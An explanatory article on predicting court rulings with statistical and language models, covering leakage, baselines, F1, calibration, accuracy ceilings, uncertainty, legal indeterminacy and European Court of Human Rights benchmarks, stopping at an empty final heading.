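# Legal judgment prediction and irreducible uncertainty in normative tasks

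## What it means to predict a ruling, and how predictions are scored

Legal judgment prediction means using a statistical model or a language model to predict the outcome of a court case from text or other data about the case. Lawyers advising clients and insurers setting money aside for claims have long made such predictions without computers. In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law itself as a prediction of what courts will do. Computational work on the problem goes back at least to the 1960s and has grown quickly since courts began putting their judgments online. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from a period of about ten years, many of which report scores above 90%. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to predict and what text it was given.

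### The ruling as a target

A judgment may run to dozens of pages, but a model usually predicts a single label, so researchers must first decide what the labels are. For the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, the labels are usually violation or no violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. For the US Supreme Court, which mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts, they are affirm or reverse, and a model can predict either the outcome of the case or each justice's vote. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, sorted 102,721 American civil cases into plaintiff losses (44%), plaintiff wins (22%) and settlements (34%). Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, labelled each claim rather than each case, because a judgment of the UK Employment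 Tribunal resolves two or three separate claims on average. Their labels were win, loss and "other", which covers results such as an order to submit more evidence. In criminal cases the target may be the length of the sentence, and the natural score is then the size of the error, so a forecast of 30 months for a 36-month sentence is off by six months.

All of these schemes discard information. In the data of Lera and colleagues, a "plaintiff loss" can be a defeat on the merits or a dismissal on procedural grounds. In the Strasbourg data released with *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021), a case counts as a violation if any one article was violated, even if the applicant lost on everything else.

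### Three tasks under one name

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) pointed out in *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions* that work on "prediction" covers three different tasks, which differ in what the model reads. In an invented example, a man spends five months in a prison cell of sixteen square metres with seven other men. He complains to the Strasbourg court under Article 3 of the Convention, which forbids inhuman or degrading treatment.

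In **outcome identification**, the model reads the whole published judgment, including the line "The Court holds that there has been a violation of Article 3", and only has to find the outcome stated there. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), summarising the scheme in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, note that a keyword search can be enough. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) searched the closing part of 912 Dutch eviction judgments for words such as "eviction" and "leave", and got 86% of the outcomes right. The search misclassified 103 of the 292 refusals as evictions. A phrase like "at this point, eviction is not necessary", for example, contains the keyword but refuses the eviction. A simple trained classifier got 92% right on a smaller test set.

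In **outcome classification** (the 2023 paper's term is "outcome-based judgement categorisation"), the input is text from the judgment with the verdict removed, most often the section on the facts. For the prisoner, that section might read: "From March to August the applicant shared a cell of 16 square metres with seven others. The Government produced no occupancy records for that period." The court wrote this after hearing both sides. The second sentence states a fact, but it is also a strong hint about the verdict, and nobody could have read it when the complaint was filed.

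**Outcome forecasting** allows only information that existed before the ruling. For some applications, the Strasbourg court publishes a suitable document called a "communicated case", which it sends to the government, often years before judgment. It contains a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them and questions for the state to answer. Here it might read: "The applicant states that he shared his cell with seven others. Did the conditions of his detention breach Article 3?" At that stage, it is not yet known whether the government has records that contradict him.

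Medvedeva and McBride argue convincingly that the facts in a judgment are not a fair substitute for the facts available beforehand. The parties dispute the facts, witnesses change their accounts at the hearing, and the court then decides which version to accept and which details matter to the legal rule it is applying. The judge has therefore already selected the facts in the judgment to fit a decision. Sometimes the wording reveals the outcome more directly. Watson and colleagues describe phrases in British tribunal judgments, such as "failed to establish", that make it nearly certain who lost. This problem is called leakage, which means that a model's input contains information that reveals the outcome and that a real forecaster would not have.

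In machine learning, "prediction" means assigning a label to an example the model has not seen before, however old that example is. Lawyers use the word to mean a statement about the future. Medvedeva and McBride found that only about 7% of the papers in their survey made predictions in the lawyers' sense.

### Accuracy, the baseline and F1

Accuracy is the share of cases a model predicts correctly. The baseline is the accuracy obtained by always predicting the most common outcome. Suppose that 100 complaints reach judgment and 75 end in a violation. Always predicting "violation" gets 75 right, so a model that gets 80 right beats the baseline by five cases. If the outcomes had split evenly, the same 80% accuracy would have beaten it by 30.

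Published accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material, and it correctly predicted 82% of the cases in the term beginning in October 2024. The Court chooses which cases to hear and tends to choose those it suspects the lower court got wrong, so always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73% of them. The model gained nine points over that guess, or about five rulings in a term of fewer than sixty cases. An older statistical method, which Stiglitz reran on the same term using only what was known at oral argument, also scored 73%. The model of Lera and colleagues was right in only 61% of its forecasts, but it chose among three outcomes and its baseline was 45%, so it gained sixteen points, which is arguably the better result.

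The baseline has to come from the same cases as the score, counted in the same way. The most common result in Lera and colleagues' full sample is plaintiff loss, but in their test set, which counts each document filed in a case as one forecast, it is settlement. In the 2020 Strasbourg data, violations made up 67% of the test cases, so always guessing a violation would have been more accurate than the three forecasting models of Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, which scored 60 to 65%. The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the models could not learn which was more common.

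A constant guess is also the least demanding baseline. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four language models on every case argued in the Supreme Court's following term and concluded that the standard metrics overstated the models' ability. Much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment, which anyone who follows the Court knows without reading the case.

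F1 is a score that makes neglect of the rarer outcome visible. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that turn out right, and recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that the model finds. Say the 80%-accurate model above answers "no violation" fifteen times and is right ten times. Its precision for that outcome is 10 out of 15, or 67%. There were 25 such cases, so its recall is 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

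F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to 0.50. For "violation" the same model has an F1 of 0.88. Averaging the outcomes with equal weight gives the macro F1, 0.69 in this case. The rule that always answers "violation" never finds a case of the other kind, so it scores zero there and its macro F1 is 0.43, a long way below the 75% it can boast in accuracy. Stiglitz's figures follow this pattern: macro F1 at the level of cases was 0.73 for the model and 0.42 for always answering "reverse".

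Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues compared classification with forecasting by running the same three types of model on the same 540 Strasbourg cases decided in 2019. They used the facts from the judgments for classification and the communicated cases for forecasting. Macro F1 was between 0.79 and 0.92 for classification and between 0.60 and 0.65 for forecasting. The gap appeared in every test year from 2016 to 2019. In 2020 it nearly disappeared because classification scores fell sharply, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

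### Scoring a probability

Accuracy and F1 give the same score to a hesitant guess and a confident one. But many models output a probability, and "70% likely to win" is more useful than "win" to a client deciding whether to settle. Such probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen, so about 70% of events given a 70% probability should occur. Calibration also matters when forecasting whether the Supreme Court will reverse a decision, because the forecaster has to combine the probabilities of nine votes, and errors in them carry over to the combined forecast.

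The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of reversal scores 0.09 if the Court reverses (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it affirms (0.7 squared). Stiglitz reports a score of 0.17 for the model's forecasts of individual votes, compared with 0.35 for predicting reversal with complete certainty each time. That baseline is easy to beat because the Brier score penalizes false certainty heavily. About 65% of the votes were to reverse, so forecasting 65% for every vote would have scored about 0.23, which the model still beats, but by much less.

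Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the forecasts by probability into bins, usually ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and how often the predicted outcome occurred. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If 48 of 60 forecasts of 90% come true, and 24 of 40 forecasts of 60% come true, the first group is off by ten points and the second by none, so the error is 0.06. Stiglitz's model had an error of 0.058, so its probabilities were off by about six points on average.

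The forecaster who said "65%" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated over that term without distinguishing one case from another. Good forecasts give probabilities that are both trustworthy and far from the average, so the Brier score, which is sensitive to both, should be reported alongside the calibration error.

### Why the test cases must come later

Any test of a model uses cases kept out of its training. These are commonly chosen at random, but for courts this overstates how well the model can forecast. Stiglitz explains that cases in one term share circumstances, such as the public mood, relations among the justices and the government's posture toward the Court. A model trained on half of a term's cases learns something about these circumstances and applies it to the other half, which a real forecaster could not do at the start of the term. Stiglitz therefore trained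 on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested on 2024.

Lera and colleagues also split their cases by date, training on the earliest 80% and testing on the latest 20%. They cut each case file off before its final disposition, and when their model compared a lawsuit with similar ones or looked up a judge's record, it could use only cases that had ended before that lawsuit began. These extra rules matter because splitting by date does not prevent leakage. A model trained on judgments up to 2018 and tested on the facts sections of 2019 judgments has a proper split but is still classifying decided cases. The cleanest design, which Medvedeva and McBride recommend, is to collect pending cases, record the forecasts and wait for the rulings.

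Splitting the data by time also makes the task harder, because law changes, judges retire, and patterns from earlier years stop holding. Some of the errors on later cases come from that drift rather than from anything about the individual case.

### When the scores stop rising

A forecasting model might pass all these tests and still level off well short of 100% accuracy, even as developers improve it. In the prisoner's case, the best available forecast might be a 60% chance of a violation. The model may be weak, and a better one would have taken account of an earlier judgment about a nearly identical cell. Or it may lack information, such as existing occupancy records that would make anyone who had seen them almost sure of the result. Or the judges could have every record and still find that the law and the facts together do not fix one correct answer, which legal theorists call indeterminacy.

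These possibilities look alike from outside. Lera and colleagues raised a simpler model's accuracy from 58% to 61% by adding the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases and the records of judges and law firms, but the additions brought no gain in the cases that were hardest to predict. They write that they cannot tell from their data whether the remaining uncertainty comes from the law or from facts outside the record, such as what the parties know privately.

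## What a limit on accuracy can and cannot show

For a ruling with two possible outcomes, such as violation and no violation, let p be the probability of a violation given what the forecaster knows about the case. The best guess is the likelier outcome, and it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two numbers. The average over all cases is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from that information:

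accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

The Bayes error is one minus the ceiling, and it equals the average of min(p, 1 − p). Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give two reasons to know it. Developers can stop working on a model that is close to the ceiling, and a model that scores above the ceiling may have trained on the test answers.

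### A ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows

Take 100 complaints to the Strasbourg court. In 70 of them the available information makes a violation 95% likely, and in the other 30 it makes one 60% likely. The best predictor answers "violation" every time and can expect to be right in 66.5 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, so the ceiling is 84.5%. (Always guessing the most common outcome scores the same here. The ideal predictor has better probabilities than that baseline but no better guesses.)

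Now suppose the forecaster learns one more fact, such as whether the government kept occupancy records for the prison. This fact divides the 30 uncertain complaints into 15 with a 90% chance of a violation and 15 with a 30% chance. The best guess for the second group is now "no violation", which is right 70% of the time. The forecaster can expect 13.5 + 10.5 = 24 correct answers out of the 30, and the overall ceiling on accuracy rises to 90.5%.

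The court and the law were the same in both calculations, so a ceiling limits how accurately that court's rulings can be predicted from a particular set of information, not how accurately they can be predicted at all. *As good as it gets?* explicitly treats the lowest achievable error as a measurement of how much information a dataset contains about an outcome. If two cases look identical in the data, any algorithm must give them the same prediction, so if they ended differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

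The ceiling also depends on the mix of cases. With 50 complaints of each kind instead of 70 and 30, the original ceiling would have been 77.5%. Two courts can have different ceilings just because more easy disputes settle before reaching one court than the other.

New information can never lower the ceiling on accuracy, because an ideal predictor could ignore it, but it may not raise the ceiling either. If the extra fact had divided the 30 complaints into 15 at 70% and 15 at 50%, the best predictor would still average 18 correct answers. But the forecasts would have been more informative, and their expected Brier score would have improved slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23.

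Nobody can observe p directly. A court decides each case once, so the data record a "yes" or a "no" rather than a probability such as 60%. Researchers can instead ask many people to label the same item and use the share who say "yes" as p. Ushio and colleagues analyse how this method can go wrong. With too few labels, the estimated ceiling is too high. If only one person labels each item, every share is 0 or 1, and the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. If two people label an evenly balanced item, they agree half the time by chance, so the estimated error averages 25% when the true figure is 50%.

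The estimated Bayes error can also be too high. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures. Its makers found the pictures by searching for the name of each object, then shrank them. Later researchers asked about 50 people to label each shrunken picture. The Bayes error estimated from their disagreements is higher than the error of an existing image model, which was wrong on only 0.05% of the pictures in a two-class version of the task. This estimate must be too high, because no model can do better than the true Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues explain that the labellers had a harder task than the one that produced the original labels, because they saw only the blurred versions. Disagreement among people gives a usable limit on accuracy only if they answer the same question, from the same material, as whoever produced the outcome.

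### Three parts of the error

Suppose a model gets 80 of the 100 complaints right using the original information, and suppose that the extra fact is the only missing one that matters. Its 20 errors then divide into three parts. A better model could have avoided 4.5 of them, the distance from 80 to the first ceiling. The missing fact accounts for another 6, the distance between the two ceilings. The last 9.5 remain even with full information. In general:

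total error = (total error − Bayes error given the input) + (Bayes error given the input − Bayes error given full information) + Bayes error given full information

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) use a similar division with only two parts in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. "Learning error" is the gap between a prediction and the true average outcome among people who look identical in the data. "Irreducible error" is the variation in outcomes among those people. It is irreducible only in the sense that no change of method can remove it while the input stays the same, so it includes both variation due to missing information and any that would remain if no information were missing. Much of this literature uses "irreducible" in this sense, which does not mean that nobody could ever predict the outcome.

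Full information also needs a definition. Here it means everything that anyone could know before the ruling, including the evidence, the law and the identity and views of the judges. Some uncertainty can survive even that. At Strasbourg, Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, note, a Chamber of seven judges hears most of the cases and decides by majority. Imagine a complaint on which each of the seven is 60% likely to find a violation, and in which they vote independently. The chance that at least four do so is

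35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.71

where 35, 21 and 7 are the numbers of ways to choose which four, five or six judges vote for a violation. A forecaster who knew each judge's leaning exactly would be right about such complaints only 71% of the time. The court is nonetheless more predictable than any one of its members, because a majority vote averages out some of the individual wavering. If each judge were 90% likely to find a violation, the majority would do so more than 99% of the time.

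This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the judges decide independently. Judges who persuade one another tend to vote together, which pulls the figure back towards 60%. The 60% could also arise because six in ten judges on the court would always find a violation on these facts and the other four never would. A forecaster who knew which seven judges were sitting could then be certain of the ruling, so the uncertainty would have come from missing information.

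The calculation also does not depend on why a judge's decisions vary. The law may leave the question open, or it may be clear and some judges may misapply it. So even if someone managed to isolate the error that remains with full information, that error would not measure legal indeterminacy.

### Chance and ignorance

Machine learning researchers distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance, like uncertainty about a fair die before it is thrown. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, like uncertainty about a die that has been thrown but is still under the cup. Researchers usually add that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

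To measure a forecast's total uncertainty, they often use its entropy, which for a yes/no question is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a forecast is zero when the predicted probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, one bit, at 50%. To divide this entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts, researchers train several models separately and compare their forecasts. For example, ten models might all give one complaint a 50% chance, while five of them give another complaint 10% and the other five give it 90%. The average forecast for each complaint is 50%, with an entropy of one bit, but the models disagree only about the second. The standard method, described in *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) and elsewhere, classifies the average entropy of the individual forecasts as aleatoric and the rest of the average forecast's entropy as epistemic. For the first complaint, the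 full one bit is aleatoric. For the second, each model's forecast has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

This is why we cannot tell from the entropy of a single forecast where the uncertainty comes from. Lera and colleagues measured how hard a civil lawsuit was by the entropy of a forecast over three outcomes, so their measure has the same limit.

Splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities, including the spread of outcomes in the data, a model's confidence, its accuracy and how much it would gain from more data. They show that the standard epistemic term only estimates the last of these, sometimes very inaccurately.

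Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple counterexample to the idea that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. Every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the model must predict the label in another region, where a single hidden bit fixes it. The model stays at 50% however much training data it has, yet one observation from the other region would settle the label. The same situation can arise in court when a legislature replaces a statute and the new one contains an ambiguous word that the highest court will read either broadly or narrowly. A million rulings under the old statute may give no evidence of which reading the court will choose, while the first ruling under the new one will decide hundreds of pending cases.

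Young therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty from two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, one that more data of the same kind would reduce and one that only a different kind of data would reduce. Uncertainty about the prisoner's missing occupancy records is of the last kind, because training a model on every judgment the court has published would not reveal what the records contained.

Young also proves that disagreement between models can fall to zero while this last kind of uncertainty stays just as large, because all the models learn from the same data to predict 50%. If several language models all give a case about even odds, that is weak evidence that the outcome is irreducibly uncertain, since they may all lack the same document.

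### Retweets and school grades

Social scientists faced the problem of prediction scores that stop improving well before legal researchers did, and two of their studies show how much can be learned from it. Both report R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one.

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) tests how well one can predict the number of times Twitter users will share a link, using only what is known when someone first posts it. The data covered 852 million posts and included each link's content and topic, the person posting it and the past success of both. The best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the subset of posts with complete data. A single feature, how widely the person's earlier posts had spread, predicted almost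 as well as all the features together. The researchers took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was random, though they allowed that better features or models might still be found.

The plateau alone is not strong evidence of randomness, because the features they added may have been the wrong ones. They also cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only a third of the variation but was very well calibrated, and infer from its calibration that its errors were partly due to chance. Calibration does not show this, because a forecaster who predicts the average for every case is also calibrated.

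Their simulation is more convincing. They built an artificial network of seven million users in which they controlled how contagious each item was, and started the same item from the same user 1,000 times, so any differences between those runs had to come from chance. With perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, the highest possible R² was about 0.93 when all items were equally contagious, but 0.60 when contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R² quickly. Increasing the error in the estimate of contagiousness from 20% to 30% reduced it from 0.8 to below 0.6. A modest lack of information can therefore lower R² about as much as a good deal of real chance, and the final score doesn't distinguish between them. These figures describe an artificial network and don't measure how predictable courts are, but the method carries over because it relies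 on repeated runs of the same case instead of an argument about a plateau.

Lundberg and colleagues followed up on a contest in which hundreds of researchers had tried to predict American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of information collected between birth and age nine. The best R² was 0.19. The team then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the best model had missed, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than it predicted.

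Some of what the surveys missed had not happened yet. One girl's father died after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and her grades collapsed. Other things had happened, but no one had asked about them. For example, an elderly neighbour got another girl ready for school every morning while the girl's mother was in trouble. Some answer options were also too coarse. A girl whose mother sometimes threw her out of the house had ticked "not very close", the worst option available, as had many children whose relationships were only distant.

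All three gaps occur in litigation. A witness may change her account at the hearing, months after the forecast. One party may hold an undisclosed letter that would decide the case. A dataset may record that the plaintiff "submitted medical evidence" without distinguishing a specialist's report from a family doctor's note.

The study also explains why the effect of more data depends on whether it adds cases or features. More cases reduce learning error but don't affect irreducible error. Adding features reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of cases. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two values, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived, and the contestants had data on only 2,121 children. So when additional case details don't improve a legal model's predictions,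 they may still contain useful information that the model was unable to learn from.

### Does the law settle the case?

The remaining possibility is that the forecaster has all the relevant information but the law does not determine the answer. Legal theorists have argued for more than a century about how often this happens.

Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. He wrote for a client who wants to know what will happen in court, and for that client an unpredictable ruling and an unsettled law are much the same. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected, among other things, that a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict their own ruling. Hart also held that general words have an "open texture", with a core of clear applications and an edge where their use is uncertain. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly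 covers a car, but the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car, so a judge ruling on the toy car must make a choice.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. As Steging and Zbiegień summarise his view, even a hard case has a right answer in principle, which a judge can find by interpreting the law properly. When the rules don't settle a case, the judge can still turn to the principles behind them. Disagreement among judges would then show only that the answer is hard to find.

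The critical legal studies movement, which was prominent in American law schools in the 1970s and 1980s, went much further than Hart. According to Yablon's *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, its central claim is that legal doctrine never compels a particular result. One of its methods was to find a counter-rule for every rule. Duncan Kennedy, a leading member, gave an example from contract law. A promise to do more than the original contract required, for nothing in return, is unenforceable, but a judge who wants to enforce it can find that the parties silently cancelled the old contract and made a new one.

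Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, answered that this proves too little. One case with only one legally acceptable result is enough to refute the claim that there are none, and such cases are easy to find. Someone who eats ice cream at home, for example, breaks no law. Solum also distinguished two conditions that the movement had treated as one. The law is indeterminate about a case if it permits every imaginable result, and underdeterminate if it permits several but rules others out. For example, the US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. A critic had argued that the rule's real purpose is to ensure maturity, so a court could admit a precocious 34-year-old. Solum replied that even on this reading the rule would exclude an immature eleven-year-old.

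In Solum's account, a case is hard when the law permits either side to win. Such cases exist, but the law still limits what the judge can do in them. Most work on prediction uses "legal indeterminacy" in a broader sense that covers both of Solum's conditions. Lera and colleagues read the legal theorist Ken Kress, writing in 1989, as taking the same middle position, that indeterminacy is real but moderate. Solum has since revised some of the views in his article.

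Scholars still defend opposite positions. Pi argues in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the set of legally correct outcomes in any dispute, so regular patterns in rulings must have causes outside the law, such as economic pressures or social conditioning. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) challenges the broad consensus among legal scholars that the law often runs out. Capps examines the usual explanations, including vague terms, balancing tests, contradictions and silence, and tentatively concludes that none of them leaves a judge without a legal answer.

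### Predictable is not the same as settled

A lawyer who has just lost a jury trial and a legal philosopher may both say that law is indeterminate and, as *Legal Indeterminacy* (2000) points out, have different thoughts in mind. The lawyer probably means that no one could have told how the jury would decide. The philosopher means that no answer was the legally correct one. Either can be true without the other:

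| | The law settles the case | The law leaves the case open |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | An eleven-year-old asks a court for a place on the US presidential ballot. | Both results are legally defensible, but the judges divide along known ideological lines. |
| **Unpredictable** | A clear rule on cell space applies, but the forecaster has not seen the occupancy records. | No court has ruled on the question, and each of the seven judges could go either way. |

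Lawyers predict many cases successfully, so critical legal scholars had to explain how rulings could be predictable if the law leaves their outcomes open. Joseph Singer, one of these scholars, argued that decisions can follow regular patterns even if legal arguments do not determine them, because anyone who knows the institution, its customs and the judge's ideology can often tell what will happen. Solum objects that judges report being constrained by rules, and that anyone who denies that constraint must explain how outside causes produce rulings without working through legal doctrine. This objection counts against the claim that doctrine never matters, but not against the more modest claim that some cases the law leaves open are predictable for political reasons. A high forecasting score cannot distinguish those cases from ones that the law decides.

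A lawsuit can be predictable even if the law does not settle it. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of their clearest cases end as they do because the defendant never contests the claim, and an uncontested claim may well succeed whether or not the law was on the plaintiff's side. The share of lawsuits that can be forecast with near certainty may therefore not be the lower bound they suggest on the share that are easy in the legal sense. Their use of measured accuracy as a lower bound on the predictability of lawsuits is safer, because more information could only improve the best forecasts.

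A case's predictability can also change without any change in the law. The prisoner's case becomes predictable once the forecaster sees the records. Whether the law settles a case depends on one's theory of law, not on the forecaster's data. Dworkin would put hardly any cases in the right-hand column of the table and Pi would put all of them there, and no accuracy score could show that either is wrong.

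### Telling the causes apart

Some of the other causes can be tested, most directly by adding information. If accuracy rises when a model receives the parties' evidence as well as the complaint, missing information was part of the problem. If accuracy does not rise, the conclusion is less clear. The decisive fact may still be absent, as it may have been when richer data brought Lera and colleagues no gain in their hardest cases. The model may have too few examples to learn from the new material. The probabilities may also have moved without crossing 50%, so the test should report the Brier score as well as accuracy.

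Another test is to keep the information fixed and change the model or add training cases. Any improvement shows that the old score was below the ceiling. If very different models stop improving at the same accuracy, a ceiling there is more plausible, though models trained on the same data can miss the same patterns. It also helps to compare the models with human forecasters who read the same documents, because people bring knowledge from elsewhere. If the forecasters are more accurate, the models missed something that helps predict the outcome.

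Calibration is worth checking before using a model's probabilities to estimate a ceiling on accuracy, but good calibration does not show that the estimate is correct. In the example of the 100 complaints, 84.5 can be expected to end in a violation. A model that received the extra fact but did not use it, and gave every complaint an 84.5% chance, would be perfectly calibrated. Its probabilities would imply a ceiling of 84.5%, although the true ceiling for its input was 90.5%. Checking calibration separately within groups would expose the mistake, since only 30% of the complaints in one group of 15 would end in a violation, but this works only for groups the researcher has thought to check.

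None of these tests repeats a case, as Martin and colleagues did in their simulation. The nearest equivalent is to give the same file to many judges, or to compare judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. If judges who have read the same file reach different results, the reason cannot be that they were given different information, although they may have filled gaps in the file with different assumptions. Using too few judges can make a case look clearer than it is. If each of three judges is 60% likely to find a violation, all three will agree 28% of the time by chance.

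If judges given the same file all agree, someone with that file could have predicted the ruling, but the judges may agree because they share an outlook and not because the law requires the result. If they split, Dworkin could still say that one side had misread the law. A lasting split among many judges would still help a forecaster, because it would show that nobody could be sure of the ruling from the file without knowing who would decide the case.

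## European Court of Human Rights benchmarks and leaked outcomes

At least 27 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride surveyed tried to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and one team reported 98% accuracy. The Court suits this kind of research because it publishes most of its documents in a free online database, HUDOC, and its judgments follow a fixed layout that a program can easily split into sections. The facts and the ruling are in different sections, but deleting the ruling may not be enough to hide the outcome.

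### From complaint to dataset

Someone who believes that a state has violated their Convention rights must first try the national courts and then apply to Strasbourg within a time limit. Most applications fail these formal tests. In 2020, according to Medvedeva and colleagues, the Court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and decided another 1,901, grouped into 762 cases. A single judge rejects most inadmissible applications. A committee of three can handle cases that closely resemble earlier ones, and a Chamber of seven or occasionally the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber decides the rest. The Court sends only 15 to 20% of applications to the government for a response, and researchers can forecast outcomes from the documents it sends, which are called communicated cases.

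A judgment sets out the procedure and the facts, then the Court's legal reasoning, and then the ruling. To make a dataset, researchers usually download the judgments and use the facts section as the input and the ruling as the label. HUDOC leaves out most single-judge rejections, so the data consist largely of complaints that have already passed a strict screening.

### The scores from 2016 to 2020

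The first result to attract wide attention came in 2016, when Nikolaos Aletras and three colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life (Articles 3, 6 and 8 of the Convention). Their model was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, and its input was counts of words and short phrases plus groups of related words. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) points out that they tested it by random cross-validation. They split the cases into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine, so it could use later rulings to classify earlier ones. The sample also underrepresented Article 6, which features in most of the Court's judgments, as O'Sullivan and Beel noted in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019). Only 80 of the 584 cases concerned it.

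A more serious problem, according to Medvedeva and colleagues, was that the input still contained some of the Court's own arguments, which referred to the outcome. Some of the same researchers had corrected this in a 2020 study, which also extended the work to nine articles and reached an average accuracy of 75%. Accuracy fell to between 58 and 68% when they trained on older cases and tested on later years. Models given only the judges' surnames were right 65% of the time. The accused state's own judge always sits on the case, so the surnames contain some information about the country but none about what happened to the applicant.

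*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced a larger benchmark of about 11,500 cases, split by date. The researchers trained their models on 7,100 cases decided up to 2013, half of them violations, and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018. Their best model used BERT, a language model that can process only about 500 words or word pieces at once. The facts of a typical test case were about 2,600 words long, so the researchers applied BERT to each paragraph separately and then combined the results. This model's macro F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a support vector machine like the one from 2016.

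In the same year, O'Sullivan and Beel trained a separate model for each of twelve articles, again on equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They tested the models on a "realistic" set, in which violations were as common as in the Court's past judgments. The models were right 68.83% of the time, compared with 86.68% for always choosing the most common past outcome for the article.

| Study | Test cases | How chosen | Score | Most common outcome |
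|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletras and colleagues, 2016 | 584, half violations | At random | 79% accuracy | 50% |
| Chalkidis and colleagues | 2,998, 66% violations | Later years | 0.82 macro F1 | 0.40 |
| O'Sullivan and Beel | 1,456, mostly violations | To match past proportions | 68.8% accuracy | 86.7% |

### Why the scores are not comparable

*The Judge Variable* (2025) lists the 79% accuracy and the 0.82 macro F1 in one table, although they are different measures. It also marks both datasets as evenly balanced, but Chalkidis and colleagues balanced their training cases and not their test cases.

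O'Sullivan and Beel's low score does not show that their models were worse than the 2016 model. A model that recognises 69% of violations and 69% of non-violations is 69% accurate on any mixture of the two. If the cases are evenly divided, that is 19 points better than always guessing the same outcome. But the Court had found a violation in 91% of past judgments on Article 6, and on that mixture the model would be 22 points less accurate than always guessing a violation. Because O'Sullivan and Beel's models were trained on balanced data, most of their mistakes were missed violations. The models beat a constant guess on only three articles, which together supplied 52 of the 1,456 test cases.

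Scores also depend on what counts as an outcome. Chalkidis and colleagues had models predict whether the Court had found any violation. When their best model had to name the articles violated, its F1 was only 0.60. In that second task, the label "not violated" covers both articles that the applicant never invoked and claims that the Court rejected. A complaint about an overcrowded cell may have nothing to do with free speech, so a model can correctly mark the free speech article "not violated" just by recognising the topic.

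Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, scored predictions of violations and rejected claims separately. A standard model had an F1 of 0.75 for violations and 0.10 for rejected claims, the latter slightly worse than random guessing. Their model, which first estimated which articles the applicant had invoked and then whether each claim had succeeded, raised the F1 for rejected claims to 0.24. A lawyer advising a client needs to tell good claims from bad ones, and the usual score gives little idea of how well a model can do this.

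### Cues with no legal relevance

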